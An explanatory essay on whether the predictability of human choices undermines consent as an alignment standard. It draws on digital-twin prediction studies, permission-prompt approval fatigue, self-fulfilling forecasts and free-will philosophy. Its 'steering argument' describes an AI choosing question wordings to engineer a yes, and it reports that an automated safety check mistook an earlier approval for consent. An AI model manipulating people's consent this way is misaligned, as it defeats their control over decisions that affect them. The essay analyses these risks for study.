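# Does the predictability of human choice undermine consent as a standard for AI alignment?

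## What would it mean to align an AI with human consent?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human goals and values. The work is partly technical, because engineers need training methods that reliably produce the behaviour they want, and partly ethical, because someone has to decide what that behaviour should be. The standard they choose is the system's alignment target. Some proposals base the target on what people say, so that the AI does only what people have agreed to or follows their stated preferences. Consent already has this kind of authority in medicine, where a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses.

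Statistical models now forecast many human choices well, which creates a problem for these proposals that surgeons mostly don't face. A system that can predict a person's answer may not need to ask, or may be able to bring about a particular answer. How much this matters depends on the purpose of consent.

### Six targets and a savings account

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an AI system that plans and carries out actions for a user in line with that user's expectations. Suppose Ana has 20,000 euros in a current account that pays no interest, and her AI assistant has access to the account. It finds a one-year deposit that pays 3 per cent, with a penalty for early withdrawal. Should it move the money?

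That depends on what the AI is meant to align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six possible targets that are easy to confuse, and each can give a different answer about Ana's savings.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal wording of Ana's request | She typed "get me the best rate", so it buys a ten-year bond |
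| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the request | It looks for a good rate that keeps the money within reach |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has left the money idle for three years, so it leaves it idle |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | She would pick the one-year deposit if she knew of it, so it moves the money there |
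| Interests | What is objectively good for her | It pays the money into a pension, a subject she avoids |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by an individual's or a society's standards | It passes over the best-paying fund because of what the fund finances |

Gabriel finds problems with every entry. Literal obedience is the mistake in the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Behaviour is ambiguous, because many different sets of goals fit the same choices: Ana may leave her money idle because she wants ready cash or because she has never looked at the account. People who have had little also learn to want little, so their choices can understate what they would otherwise hope for. Someone has to apply a corrective filter to actual preferences to get informed ones, and a fully informed person can still want to hurt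 herself or others. An AI aligned with people's interests would still need a way to trade one person's good against another's. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

Stated preference, meaning what a person says they want when asked, has no separate row because it is an input to the first two. It often differs from revealed preference, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to a long line of psychological research on the gap between what people say and what they do. When the two conflict, behaviour is not necessarily the better guide to what people want, because circumstances constrain what they do and many are unsure what they want.

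Consent is also missing from Gabriel's list, but for a better reason. Each target on the list is a goal for the AI, whereas consent is a condition on acting at all. The assistant could aim at Ana's interests, work out that the deposit serves them best, and still leave the money where it is until she agrees. Gabriel's favoured target allows for this, since principles can combine a person's own direction with fixed limits on what the AI may do. But few writers on alignment have developed the idea. The *Consent* topic page on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, lists three posts.

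### What counts as informed consent

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. Informed consent is permission that meets four conditions: the person giving it is competent, has received the relevant information, understands it and decides voluntarily.

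Disclosure means telling the person the nature, purpose, risks and benefits of a proposal, and the alternatives to it. Ana needs to hear about the withdrawal penalty but not the history of the bank. Courts have used three standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her idea of a good life. The last is the hardest for a busy doctor to meet. An assistant with years of Ana's messages might meet it rather well, so prediction could support consent as well as undermine it.

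Consent also requires understanding, because people can hear a disclosure and miss its point. Participants in clinical trials often overestimate how much they will benefit, even after a plain explanation. Competence, which medical writers also call capacity, is the ability to take in information and use it to make a decision.

Voluntariness is harder to define. The medical review *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015) defines it as deciding without coercion or persuasion. Taken literally, that seems too strict, since a doctor who recommends an operation is persuading the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concentrates on narrower problems such as coercion, which philosophers usually define as threatening to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Some bioethicists also worry about offers so tempting that they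 impair judgment. There is still disagreement about whether milder influence, such as putting the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis, invalidates consent.

Nobody applies all four conditions in full to every decision. A patient who holds out her arm for a routine blood test has given enough consent. The requirements are stricter when the risk is higher, when the matter is more private or value-laden, and when the practitioner has a greater conflict of interest or less supervision. By this standard, the assistant can pay Ana's phone bill on a standing instruction, but it should get her considered consent before it locks up her savings, especially if the company behind it earns a commission on the deposit.

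### Consent as evidence and consent as permission

When Ana says yes, her answer does two jobs at once.

It is evidence of what she wants. Suppose her records make it 90 per cent likely that she wants the move. Suppose also that if she wants it she will say yes 95 times in 100, and if she doesn't she will still say yes 20 times in 100, out of haste or because she misread the message. By Bayes' rule, her yes raises the probability to

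(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98.

That is a modest gain, and another year of bank statements might have provided as much. If Ana instead taps yes 95 times in 100 whether or not she wants the move, the probability that she wants it stays at 90 per cent, and her answer adds no information. A yes is evidence of consent only to the extent that people say it more often when they mean it than when they don't.

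Ana's consent also changes what others may do. The company that runs the assistant has a duty to leave her money alone, and her agreement cancels that duty. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of lending a car. The owner's consent releases the borrower from an obligation not to take it, though taking it may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car. Similarly, if the deposit Ana agreed to turns out to be a bad investment, the company still has not taken her money without her consent.

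Philosophers disagree about what it takes to use this power. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) lists as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough or the person must also express it. On the mental-state view, Ana consents once she inwardly waives her claim. On the behavioural view, nothing changes until she communicates the waiver, or at least tries to. Renzo proposes that full consent requires both her inward waiver and some sensitivity to it in whoever acts on it. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective, and whoever acted may still owe her an apology or an explanation. This disagreement matters more for a machine that infers states of mind from data than it does between people, where it can look like a quibble.

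A refusal can withhold permission even when it is weak evidence of what the person wants. If Ana says no because she misread the interest rate, the assistant still lacks her permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious case, in which a competent patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct him. Medical practice still forbids restraining him to operate. Conversely, if Ana writes to a friend that she wishes somebody would put her savings in a deposit, the assistant has strong evidence of what she wants but no permission to act.

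The usual justifications for informed consent divide along the same line. One is that patients are the best judges of their own good. This treats consent as evidence of what is good for them, so the justification weakens when someone else can judge better. The encyclopedia mentions language models that might predict which treatments patients would have been glad to receive, despite refusing them. Another justification is that a person's body belongs to her. This treats consent as permission, and it applies even when touching her would do no harm and her refusal is foolish.

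### How current systems use what people say

Developers gather stated preferences in bulk when they train language models. In the common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second model learns to predict those verdicts, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Li describes this method and its relatives, including versions in which another AI supplies the ratings. Li discusses them under revealed preferences, and a rating is indeed a choice of sorts, but the rater is answering a question and doesn't have to live with the result, so "stated" seems the better word. Either way ratings serve only as evidence. A stranger who preferred one answer to another has not permitted anyone to do anything with Ana's money. (Critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whom Li summarises, would drop preferences as the target in favour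 of norms suited to each system's role.)

Permission prompts are closer to consent in the strict sense. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, stops before a risky step and waits for approval. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts, though they rejected 39 per cent of the longer plans the agent proposed. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The testers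 were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but the decline within sessions looks like fatigue.

An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts with that check by default on most of its paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the check let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval as consent to the new action.

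No agent can ask about everything, so any workable consent standard has to let some approvals cover steps that the person never saw. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. That comes close to the medical duty of disclosure. But OpenAI also expects its agents to fill in the details of vague instructions while keeping side effects under control.

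Consent appeals most to people who don't trust an AI's own judgment. To serve Ana's interests or society's values, a system has to identify them correctly, and an error may be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, traces most foreseeable failures of safety to harmful values (sometimes subtle ones), limited knowledge, or a lack of wisdom. A rule that the assistant must ask first and accept a no would protect Ana even if the assistant had all of these faults, provided that it asked honestly. Anthropic doesn't rely on such a rule alone. It wants its models to use good judgment in new situations instead of following rules mechanically, although the constitution makes not undermining human oversight their first priority.

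### Three arguments from prediction

Three arguments hold that prediction spoils this appeal. People often run them together, but they rest on different premises and could fail separately.

The freedom argument concerns the person who chooses:

1. A model can predict a person's choice with high accuracy.
2. A choice that a model can predict with high accuracy is not free.
3. A choice that is not free cannot give valid consent.

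Therefore, the person's choice cannot give valid consent.

Premise 1 raises the empirical questions of how well models forecast human choices and whether the forecasts stay accurate once people know about them. Premise 2 raises a question from the philosophy of free will, whether a predictable choice can still be free. That question also bears on premise 3, because the conclusion follows only if "free" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3.

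The redundancy argument concerns the act of asking:

1. An AI can predict what a person would answer if it asked.
2. The only reason to ask is to find out the answer.
3. Asking for an answer that one can already predict reveals nothing new.

Therefore, asking adds nothing.

The evidence on predictive accuracy tests premises 1 and 3, because if a forecast is sometimes wrong, asking can still provide new information. Whether an AI that can predict the answer still has to ask depends mostly on premise 2, which treats consent purely as evidence.

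The steering argument concerns the system that does the asking:

1. An AI can predict how a person would answer under each of several ways of putting a question.
2. An AI that can predict this, and that also controls how it puts the question, can get whichever of those answers it favours.
3. For almost any proposal, some way of putting it gets a yes.
4. If an AI could have got a yes to almost any proposal, the yes it does get is neither good evidence of what the person wants nor valid permission.

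Therefore, agreement given to such an AI is neither good evidence nor valid permission.

Premises 1 and 2 raise the question of how predicting a choice turns into steering it. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, sees a similar problem in respecting the wishes of anyone over whom one has great power. Experiments test premise 3 by measuring how easily people's stated preferences shift. Premise 4 needs an account of when influence makes consent invalid, and a definition of manipulation that still works for an AI that foresees how people will respond to everything it might show them. Safeguards for consent mostly target premise 2, for instance by not letting the AI word the question.

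## How well can human choices be predicted, and what changes when people know?

All three arguments assume that an AI can predict what people will choose, but the evidence for that is recent and uneven. Language models forecast choices in repetitive laboratory tasks fairly well and often come close to the average answers of large groups, but they are much worse at predicting how one person differs from the people around her. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who never heard the forecast, and knowing about a forecast can change what people do.

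### Choices in the laboratory

The largest tests use psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In many of these tasks, a participant makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as between two slot machines whose payouts she has to discover. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on the transcripts to predict each choice from everything the participant had seen and done earlier in the session. They named the resulting model Centaur.

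The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the choices these people made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Since e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, against 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

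Centaur kept its advantage on tasks outside its training data. In a version of a familiar task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets, it scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. With three slot machines instead of two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. People's answers to logical reasoning problems were much harder to predict. Centaur scored 1.65 on these, which means it typically gave a probability of only about 19 per cent to the answer a person chose, though plain Llama did worse.

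The model already had data on these people doing the task. An AI agent that has seen Ana approve forty permission prompts has similar data for predicting her response to the forty-first. But she may only once have to decide what to do with 20,000 euros, so the agent may have no earlier examples of that decision to use.

Two years later Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, enlarged the collection to 208,021 people and nearly 26 million responses, and tested a wide range of models on it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to be a useful assistant. The second stage made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The loss was small, averaging around a tenth of a standard deviation, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. Binz and colleagues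 suggest one possible reason, which is that assistants learn to give correct answers where people rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes.

They also tested whether a persona helps by inserting a short mock interview before each transcript. It gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any diagnosis or questionnaire scores on file. This barely changed the fit (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). The result was the same with or without assistant training, and when they restricted the test to developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. This is probably because the transcript already shows how the participant behaves in the task, so details like age and schooling add little. Still, the result is evidence against the common shortcut of telling a chat model who somebody is and trusting it to answer as that person would.

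### Digital twins and people's own consistency

A digital twin, which goes further than a persona, is a language model given one person's own past answers and used to predict her next ones. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public collection of digital twins, put roughly 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics to 2,058 Americans, which took each of them nearly two and a half hours. A language model then used each person's answers to predict her responses in 17 further tasks. Sixteen were well-known experiments on biases in judgment, and the last asked which products she would buy at given prices. The twins' predictions scored 71.7 per cent for accuracy.

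That figure includes partial credit, so it is not the share of answers the twins got right. A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but an answer on a scale gets credit for being close. If Ana picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin picks 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 83 per cent. This scoring is generous enough that answers drawn at random score 59.2 per cent.

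People don't match themselves perfectly either. Test-retest consistency measures how well a person's answers agree with her own earlier answers to the same questions. Toubia and colleagues repeated the 17 tasks at least two weeks later, and people scored 81.7 per cent against themselves. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives about 88 per cent, and later papers often quote that figure. It flatters the twins, because random answers would earn 72 per cent by the same division. On a scale that runs from random guessing at 0 to people's own consistency at 100, the twins stand at

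(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 56 per cent.

Even a small move along a scale lowers the closeness score, so the score can't show that people contradicted themselves on 18 per cent of the items. Measuring contradictions requires counting exact matches. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they then filled in surveys twice, two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, they repeated their earlier answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so about one answer in five changed. Some of those changes will be slips and some will be real changes of mind, and on some questions people probably had no settled view.

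Researchers use retest consistency as the benchmark for a twin, but a twin could exceed it. Suppose that on any given day Ana answers yes to some yes-or-no question with probability 0.9. Two of her answers will then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, close to the measured figures, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. A good enough model could therefore predict Ana's next answer better than her own last answer does, though the twins in these studies do not yet do so.

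The current version of Park and colleagues' work, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicts people's answers fairly closely. A twin given only a person's demographics matched 60.4 per cent of that person's answers, barely more than the 59.3 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2 per cent.

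Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers matched that person only 0.2 points more closely than twins built from 14 demographic facts.

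| Study and scoring | Simple guess | Demographics only | Rich personal data | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues, closeness | 59.2% (random) | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, closeness | 62.9% (random) | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |
| Park and colleagues, exact match | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

A twin with no information about its person scored 73.4 per cent in the new studies, so nearly all of the accuracy came from what the model had learned about how people generally answer. The personal data did help to rank people. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20 with full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal data, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not change these results much.

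The relevance of the twins' information to the questions probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A personality questionnaire gives much less evidence of somebody's view of a new hiring algorithm. The same limit appears in the interview study, whose participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger. The two-hour interviews did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed twins missed by 0.29 on average, while simply predicting the average choice missed by 0.28.

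The data needed to predict someone's choices need not come from a special interview. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household panel designed for other purposes. Their best twins reached 78.8 per cent closeness on 183 withheld questions, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. The questions differ from those in the American studies, so the scores are not directly comparable. Data collected from the same people year after year resemble what a bank or an AI assistant already holds. An assistant with Ana's payments and messages would probably predict her decision about the deposit better than the twins predicted people's reactions to unfamiliar topics.

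Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data may narrow some of these gaps. In the interview study, the gaps by education and income shrank until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

### Groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's answers accurately overall while predicting its individual members poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*. If a set of predictions matches the real answers perfectly in average and spread, shuffling the predictions at random among the people changes neither, even though the predictions now belong to the wrong people. They found much the same pattern when they rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with digital twins, which could reproduce average effects but gave little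 information about who differed from the average.

Group forecasts can also require few resources. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a model that predicted no difference. Its predicted spread of answers was off by about 6 percentage points, so correcting it would mean moving about 6 in 100 respondents to a different answer. These results are for survey series that the model had seen in training, which makes the task easier.

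Digital twins can also be far off the average human answer. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death but protects against a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused, but only 4 per cent of their twins did. In the 19 later studies, the average twin answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a poll of ten people.

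The freedom and redundancy arguments depend on forecasts of individual choices. If 80 per cent of savers would accept the deposit, the assistant still doesn't know whether Ana would. Group forecasts can be enough for the steering argument, because a company that wants more customers to accept may not care which of them do.

### Plain and conditional prediction

If the assistant is 90 per cent confident that Ana will agree to the deposit, it has made a plain prediction. A conditional prediction gives a probability for each way of putting the question, perhaps 85 per cent if the message opened with the withdrawal penalty and 95 per cent if it opened with the interest rate. A model can make good plain predictions just by learning that Ana says yes to most things, but only conditional predictions help anyone choose the wording.

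Most of the accuracy figures above concern plain prediction. The evidence on conditional prediction comes mainly from experiments that give different groups different versions of a question. In the classic framing problem, for example, people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains. A twin study reproduces the effect if the twins' answers shift in the same direction as people's. The *Twin-2K-500* twins reproduced about half of the 16 effects, including this one. Their answers shifted in the opposite direction for the sunk cost effect, which is the tendency to keep using something because one has already paid for it.

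Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same data with six newer models. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, while the number of effects reproduced ranged from 5 to 11 out of 16. The model that reproduced 11 effects was not the most accurate for individuals. That model was one of three from DeepSeek, none of which reproduced the framing effect.

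Some apparent successes may come from a model reproducing results in its training data. Peng and colleagues tested their digital twins for a default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a famous experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. The training data presumably included descriptions of the famous experiment.

The most favourable evidence for conditional prediction is also the most relevant to steering. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their participants and on the twins. Effects were larger in the fully informed twins, typically by a factor of five, but the order of the experiments from weakest to strongest effect was almost correct, with a correlation of 0.92. A system looking for the most effective wording needs only the order. However, five experiments are too few to show that this holds in general, and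 accuracy in ranking different experiments may not carry over to ranking different wordings of one request.

Conditional predictions about a single person are hard even to check. Ana can read the message that opens with the penalty or the one that opens with the interest rate, but if she reads both, the first may affect her response to the second. Researchers can compare the average responses of two groups, and they can check the forecast for the version Ana saw, but they can't observe how she would have responded to the other version. Claims that a system knows which wording works on a particular person therefore go beyond most of this evidence, though even rough forecasts can be useful to someone who makes many attempts at persuasion.

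### Forecasts that people hear

So far nobody has told Ana what the model predicts. If the assistant says "you are going to accept", she can refuse just to prove it wrong. Philosophers have studied an extreme version of this case since Scriven (1965) published *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He argued that in some situations nobody could predict what a person will do, however much they knew and however well they calculated.

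Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, reduces the problem to a box with a green light and a red light that receives a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build, and every part of it can obey strict physical laws. If the forecast is x, with 0 for red and 1 for green, the box outputs 1 − x. The forecast comes true only if x = 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. More data and faster computers don't help, because the forecast helps cause what the box does.

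People can do the same. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, imagines someone whose policy is to act against any forecast she hears, and argues that nothing necessarily prevents her from doing so.

This looks like a contradiction if determinism is true. The past would then fix what she does, so a being that knew the whole past should be able to work out her choice and announce it. Ismael replies that no forecaster inside the world could have enough information. The events a forecaster knows about fix the future only if nothing else interferes, and no observation from inside the world can establish that nothing will. So the paradox limits what forecasters can truthfully announce, but leaves open whether a determined choice can be free.

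Scriven's own version of the argument is more ambitious because the forecaster need not announce anything. The contrarian has the same information and works out the forecast for himself. Lewis (2009), in a reply first published in the 1960s, objected that this version tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. Each calculation has to take account of the other, and Scriven gives no reason to think that both could finish. The version with an announced forecast doesn't need this assumption.

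The forecaster can avoid this paradox by keeping the prediction secret. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes a forecaster who seals her prediction in an envelope and lets the other person open it only after he has acted. He can't defy a forecast he hasn't read, and afterwards he can see that she knew what he would do. An AI can likewise withhold its prediction of Ana's answer, and the paradox doesn't protect her from an AI that does so.

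### One crowd, three true forecasts

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast about a group can be correct even when people react to it. Let f(p) be the share of people who agree to something after hearing that a share p will agree. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point.

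At least one fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the response. Because f(p) is a share, it can't be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, so f(p) must equal p somewhere from 0 to 1. Even a crowd that tends to do the opposite of what is forecast has a fixed point. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of one half comes true. A lone contrarian has no fixed point because his response to a yes-or-no forecast has to jump from one extreme to the other.

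There may also be several fixed points. Suppose that

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This is the probability that at least two out of three people agree if each of them agrees with probability p. One could imagine that everyone pictures asking three acquaintances, uses the announced share to guess what they would say, and goes with the majority. Setting f(p) = p and collecting the terms gives

p(2p − 1)(1 − p) = 0,

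so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. If the forecaster announces that nobody will agree, nobody does. If she announces that everybody will, everybody does.

Her perfect record then doesn't show whether she discovered the outcome or selected it. She could even say truthfully that she publishes only accurate forecasts. If the company behind Ana's assistant could choose between telling its customers that nobody will take the deposit and telling them that everyone will, it would clearly prefer one of the two.

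The three forecasts are not equally stable. If the forecaster announces that 60 per cent will agree, 65 per cent do. If she then announces each group's result to the next group, the figure rises to 72, 80 and then 90 per cent. Starting from 40 per cent, it falls towards zero in the same way. Small errors in the forecast of one half therefore grow from group to group, while small errors near 0 or 1 shrink.

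If each extra percentage point in the forecast always moves people's response by less than one point, there is only one fixed point, so the forecaster has nothing to choose from. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, for instance, only a forecast of one half comes true. In the middle of the curve in the earlier example, each extra point moves the response by one and a half points. Whether real crowds ever react that strongly to a forecast is an empirical question.

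### Forecasts that people only know about

A forecast can affect people who know it exists, even if they haven't seen it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people, using a real-money version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

The participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A contains 1 dollar. Box B contains 3 dollars if an AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She learns that the AI has already made its prediction, but not what it predicted, and nothing she does now can change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore always pays 1 dollar more than taking only Box B. But if the AI predicts well, participants who take only Box B will tend to find 3 dollars in it.

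In Study 1, with 200 people, 41 per cent of those who heard about an AI took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. Study 2, with 601 people, found a bigger difference, with 45 per cent taking only Box B when an AI was responsible and about 15 per cent when a random generator was. Some participants also talked with a chatbot that asked personal questions and ended by hinting that it knew what they would do, but this made no further difference (42 per cent). In the two studies combined, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B, and so giving up the sure dollar, by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

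About 43 per cent of the people in the AI groups gave up the dollar. If Box B was full, each of them took home 3 dollars instead of 4, which reduced the groups' earnings by 10.7 per cent. If it was empty, each took home nothing instead of 1 dollar, which reduced the groups' earnings by 42.9 per cent.

Trust in the AI's accuracy does not seem to fully explain why people took only Box B. In Study 2, participants estimated on average that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62 times in 100. If q is the probability of a correct prediction, someone who treats her own choice as a clue to the prediction expects 3q dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both. The first is larger only when q is above two thirds, which is higher than the average estimate. People who took one box also did not rate the AI's accuracy reliably higher than people who took both.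 Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI changed how people reasoned about the choice, as well as what they believed about the AI. Participants' views on free will and determinism were not associated with their choices.

Study 3 presented 303 people with imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire you, based on a prediction of whether you would go to interviews elsewhere, and you now have to decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, participants gave up the extra benefit in 10.6 per cent of answers when the story mentioned no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when human experts had. So the influence comes from believing that you have been predicted, whether by an AI or by people.

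In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the second group, the share taking only Box B fell over time but was still 30.6 per cent in the last round, twice the level with the random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado interpret this as the AI's influence persisting after repeated wrong predictions. The comparison is loose, because the people with the random generator had played only once. The prediction also failed only for participants who kept taking Box B alone.

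None of the four studies involved a real prediction. In Study 1, for example, the program always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B. The experiments therefore measure how people act when they believe an AI has predicted their choice, and an AI with a proven record might affect them more. The experiments also show how such a record could arise. Over the five rounds of Study 4, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Part of the rise is ordinary learning, because people who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to start taking both boxes. But anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people.

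## Is a predictable choice still a free one?

According to the freedom argument, a choice that can be accurately predicted isn't free, and consent that isn't free isn't valid. Few philosophers on any side of the free will debate would accept the first step. Some think a choice can be free even when earlier causes made it inevitable, so they don't see prediction as a threat to freedom. Their opponents mostly see the threat in those causes, which would exist even if nobody predicted the choice.

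### Prediction without determinism

Ruth has gallstones, and her surgeon recommends removing her gallbladder. Before the appointment, a hospital model estimates from her records a 96 per cent probability that she will agree. Nobody tells her about the estimate. She hears about the risks, thinks it over for a night and agrees.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The model's success doesn't show that they fixed Ruth's choice. If her decision had been partly random, with a 96 per cent chance of a yes, the model could have made the same forecast. Even a perfect record would prove little, because someone whose every choice has a genuine 1 per cent chance of going the other way will still match fifty forecasts in a row with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

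Determined events can also be impossible to predict. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias imagine a chain of dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and then switches on a New Year sign. As you push the first domino, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation arrives just before the last domino falls and disables the switch. Every event may follow from earlier ones, but nothing travels faster than light, so no signal could have warned you of the flare when you started.

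Premise 2 of the freedom argument therefore needs support that doesn't rely on determinism. Libertarianism, here the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, doesn't necessarily provide it. Robert Kane, who defends libertarianism in *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues), allows that a choice can follow predictably from a settled character and still be free, provided that the person formed her character partly through earlier choices that nothing determined. If Ruth became level-headed in that way, then on his view her level-headed yes is free, however easy it was to foresee.

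### Hume, Mill and Kant on foreseeing what people do

Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if prior causes fully determine it. Compatibilists have long held that any sensible account of freedom has to fit the familiar fact that human conduct is predictable. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume remarked that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later. That example leaves open who will take the purse, but Hume was equally confident about individuals. He was as sure that an honest, wealthy friend would not stab him for his silver inkstand as that his house would not fall down. He added that a condemned prisoner foresees his guards' refusal to consent to his escape as clearly as he foresees what the axe will do. The refusal is still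 the guards' own decision, even though it is about as predictable as a decision can be.

Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as one wills, and he thought everyone has it except a prisoner in chains. Ruth has it, because she would have gone home if she had chosen to refuse. Hume also argued that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from something lasting in their character. If Ruth's yes didn't come from what she cares about, it would be harder to predict, but it would also be less her own choice.

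People sometimes feel that they could surprise anyone who tried to predict them. Hume answered that someone who does the unexpected to prove her liberty is still acting on a motive, the desire to prove it. Ismael's contrarian, who acts against every forecast she hears, is an example.

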